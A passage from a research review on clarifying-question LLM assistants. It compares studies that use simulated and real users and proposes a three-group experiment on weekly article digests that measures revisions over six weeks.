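These differences matter for training as well as testing. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a model told to act like a user and another with a model fitted to real chats. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, while the one trained with the fitted model beat it 58% of the time. This result is a reason to doubt improvements measured only with simulated users, such as CLARITI's. The question-asking model that Pranav M R and colleagues trained, however, also performed well with real participants.

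Comparing an interview with a quick draft requires testing with people, even if simulated replies are realistic. *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that a simulation can produce realistic responses and still get the difference between two treatments wrong.

### An experiment that would test the main claim

The existing studies each supply part of what is needed:

| Study | Useful part | What it lacks |
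|---|---|---|
| Feed experiment (Popowski and colleagues) | Participants' own goals; a written-guidance group | A group that revises a draft; equal time; a count of revisions; a follow-up |
| GATE (Li and colleagues) | The same time limit for everyone | A finished result to revise; a follow-up |
| Everyday decisions (Zheng and colleagues) | An immediate-answer group; a count of requested changes | Written guidance; weeks of use |
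| Bonsai (El Malki and colleagues) | Weeks of use; a record of revisions | A comparison group |
| Ask2Decide (Tang and colleagues) | Separate scores for first and final plans | Users with goals of their own |

A new experiment could use a weekly digest of articles, because participants would need fresh results every week. Researchers would recruit people who actually want one, have each write a one-sentence request, and randomly assign them to three groups. Each person would get 15 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for the system:

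- **Interview:** They answer questions, check the specification and use any remaining time to revise the first digest.
- **Written guidance:** They expand their request with the help of a checklist, then revise the digest in the same way.
- **Immediate draft:** They get a digest based on their one sentence and spend the whole time revising it.

The same model would write every final specification in the same format, so that better-organized text couldn't explain the interview's advantage.

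A week later, the system would choose 20 new articles using each person's final specification and 20 using their original sentence. Participants would rate all 40 in a shuffled list without being told which text had been used to choose each one. Some would still recognize their own requests, but it would be harder to favor a result they had worked on. They should also rate a complete digest, since a shuffled list can't show whether the articles are too similar. Everyone would also rate the same separate set of articles before and after the session, to detect any change in their standards.

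The immediate-draft group works by revising, so revisions during the 15 minutes shouldn't count against it. The researchers would instead count the changes people make over the next six weeks and the time those changes take. They could also occasionally plant an article that breaks a firm requirement and tell participants about it at the end. If one group makes fewer changes but also misses more of the planted articles, it may be checking less. At six weeks, the researchers would contact everyone, including people who had stopped reading.

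The researchers would need about 165 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the feed experiment (48% against 33%). They would need more to allow for dropouts and to compare three groups.

A digest is quick to judge and easy to change, so the immediate draft could well do better than the interview. The researchers should repeat the experiment with something slower to check, such as a research report. If interviewed participants rated their reports higher but spent just as long correcting them, the interview would have improved the result without reducing rework. If they did no better on either measure, asking questions first would be hard to justify for tasks like these.
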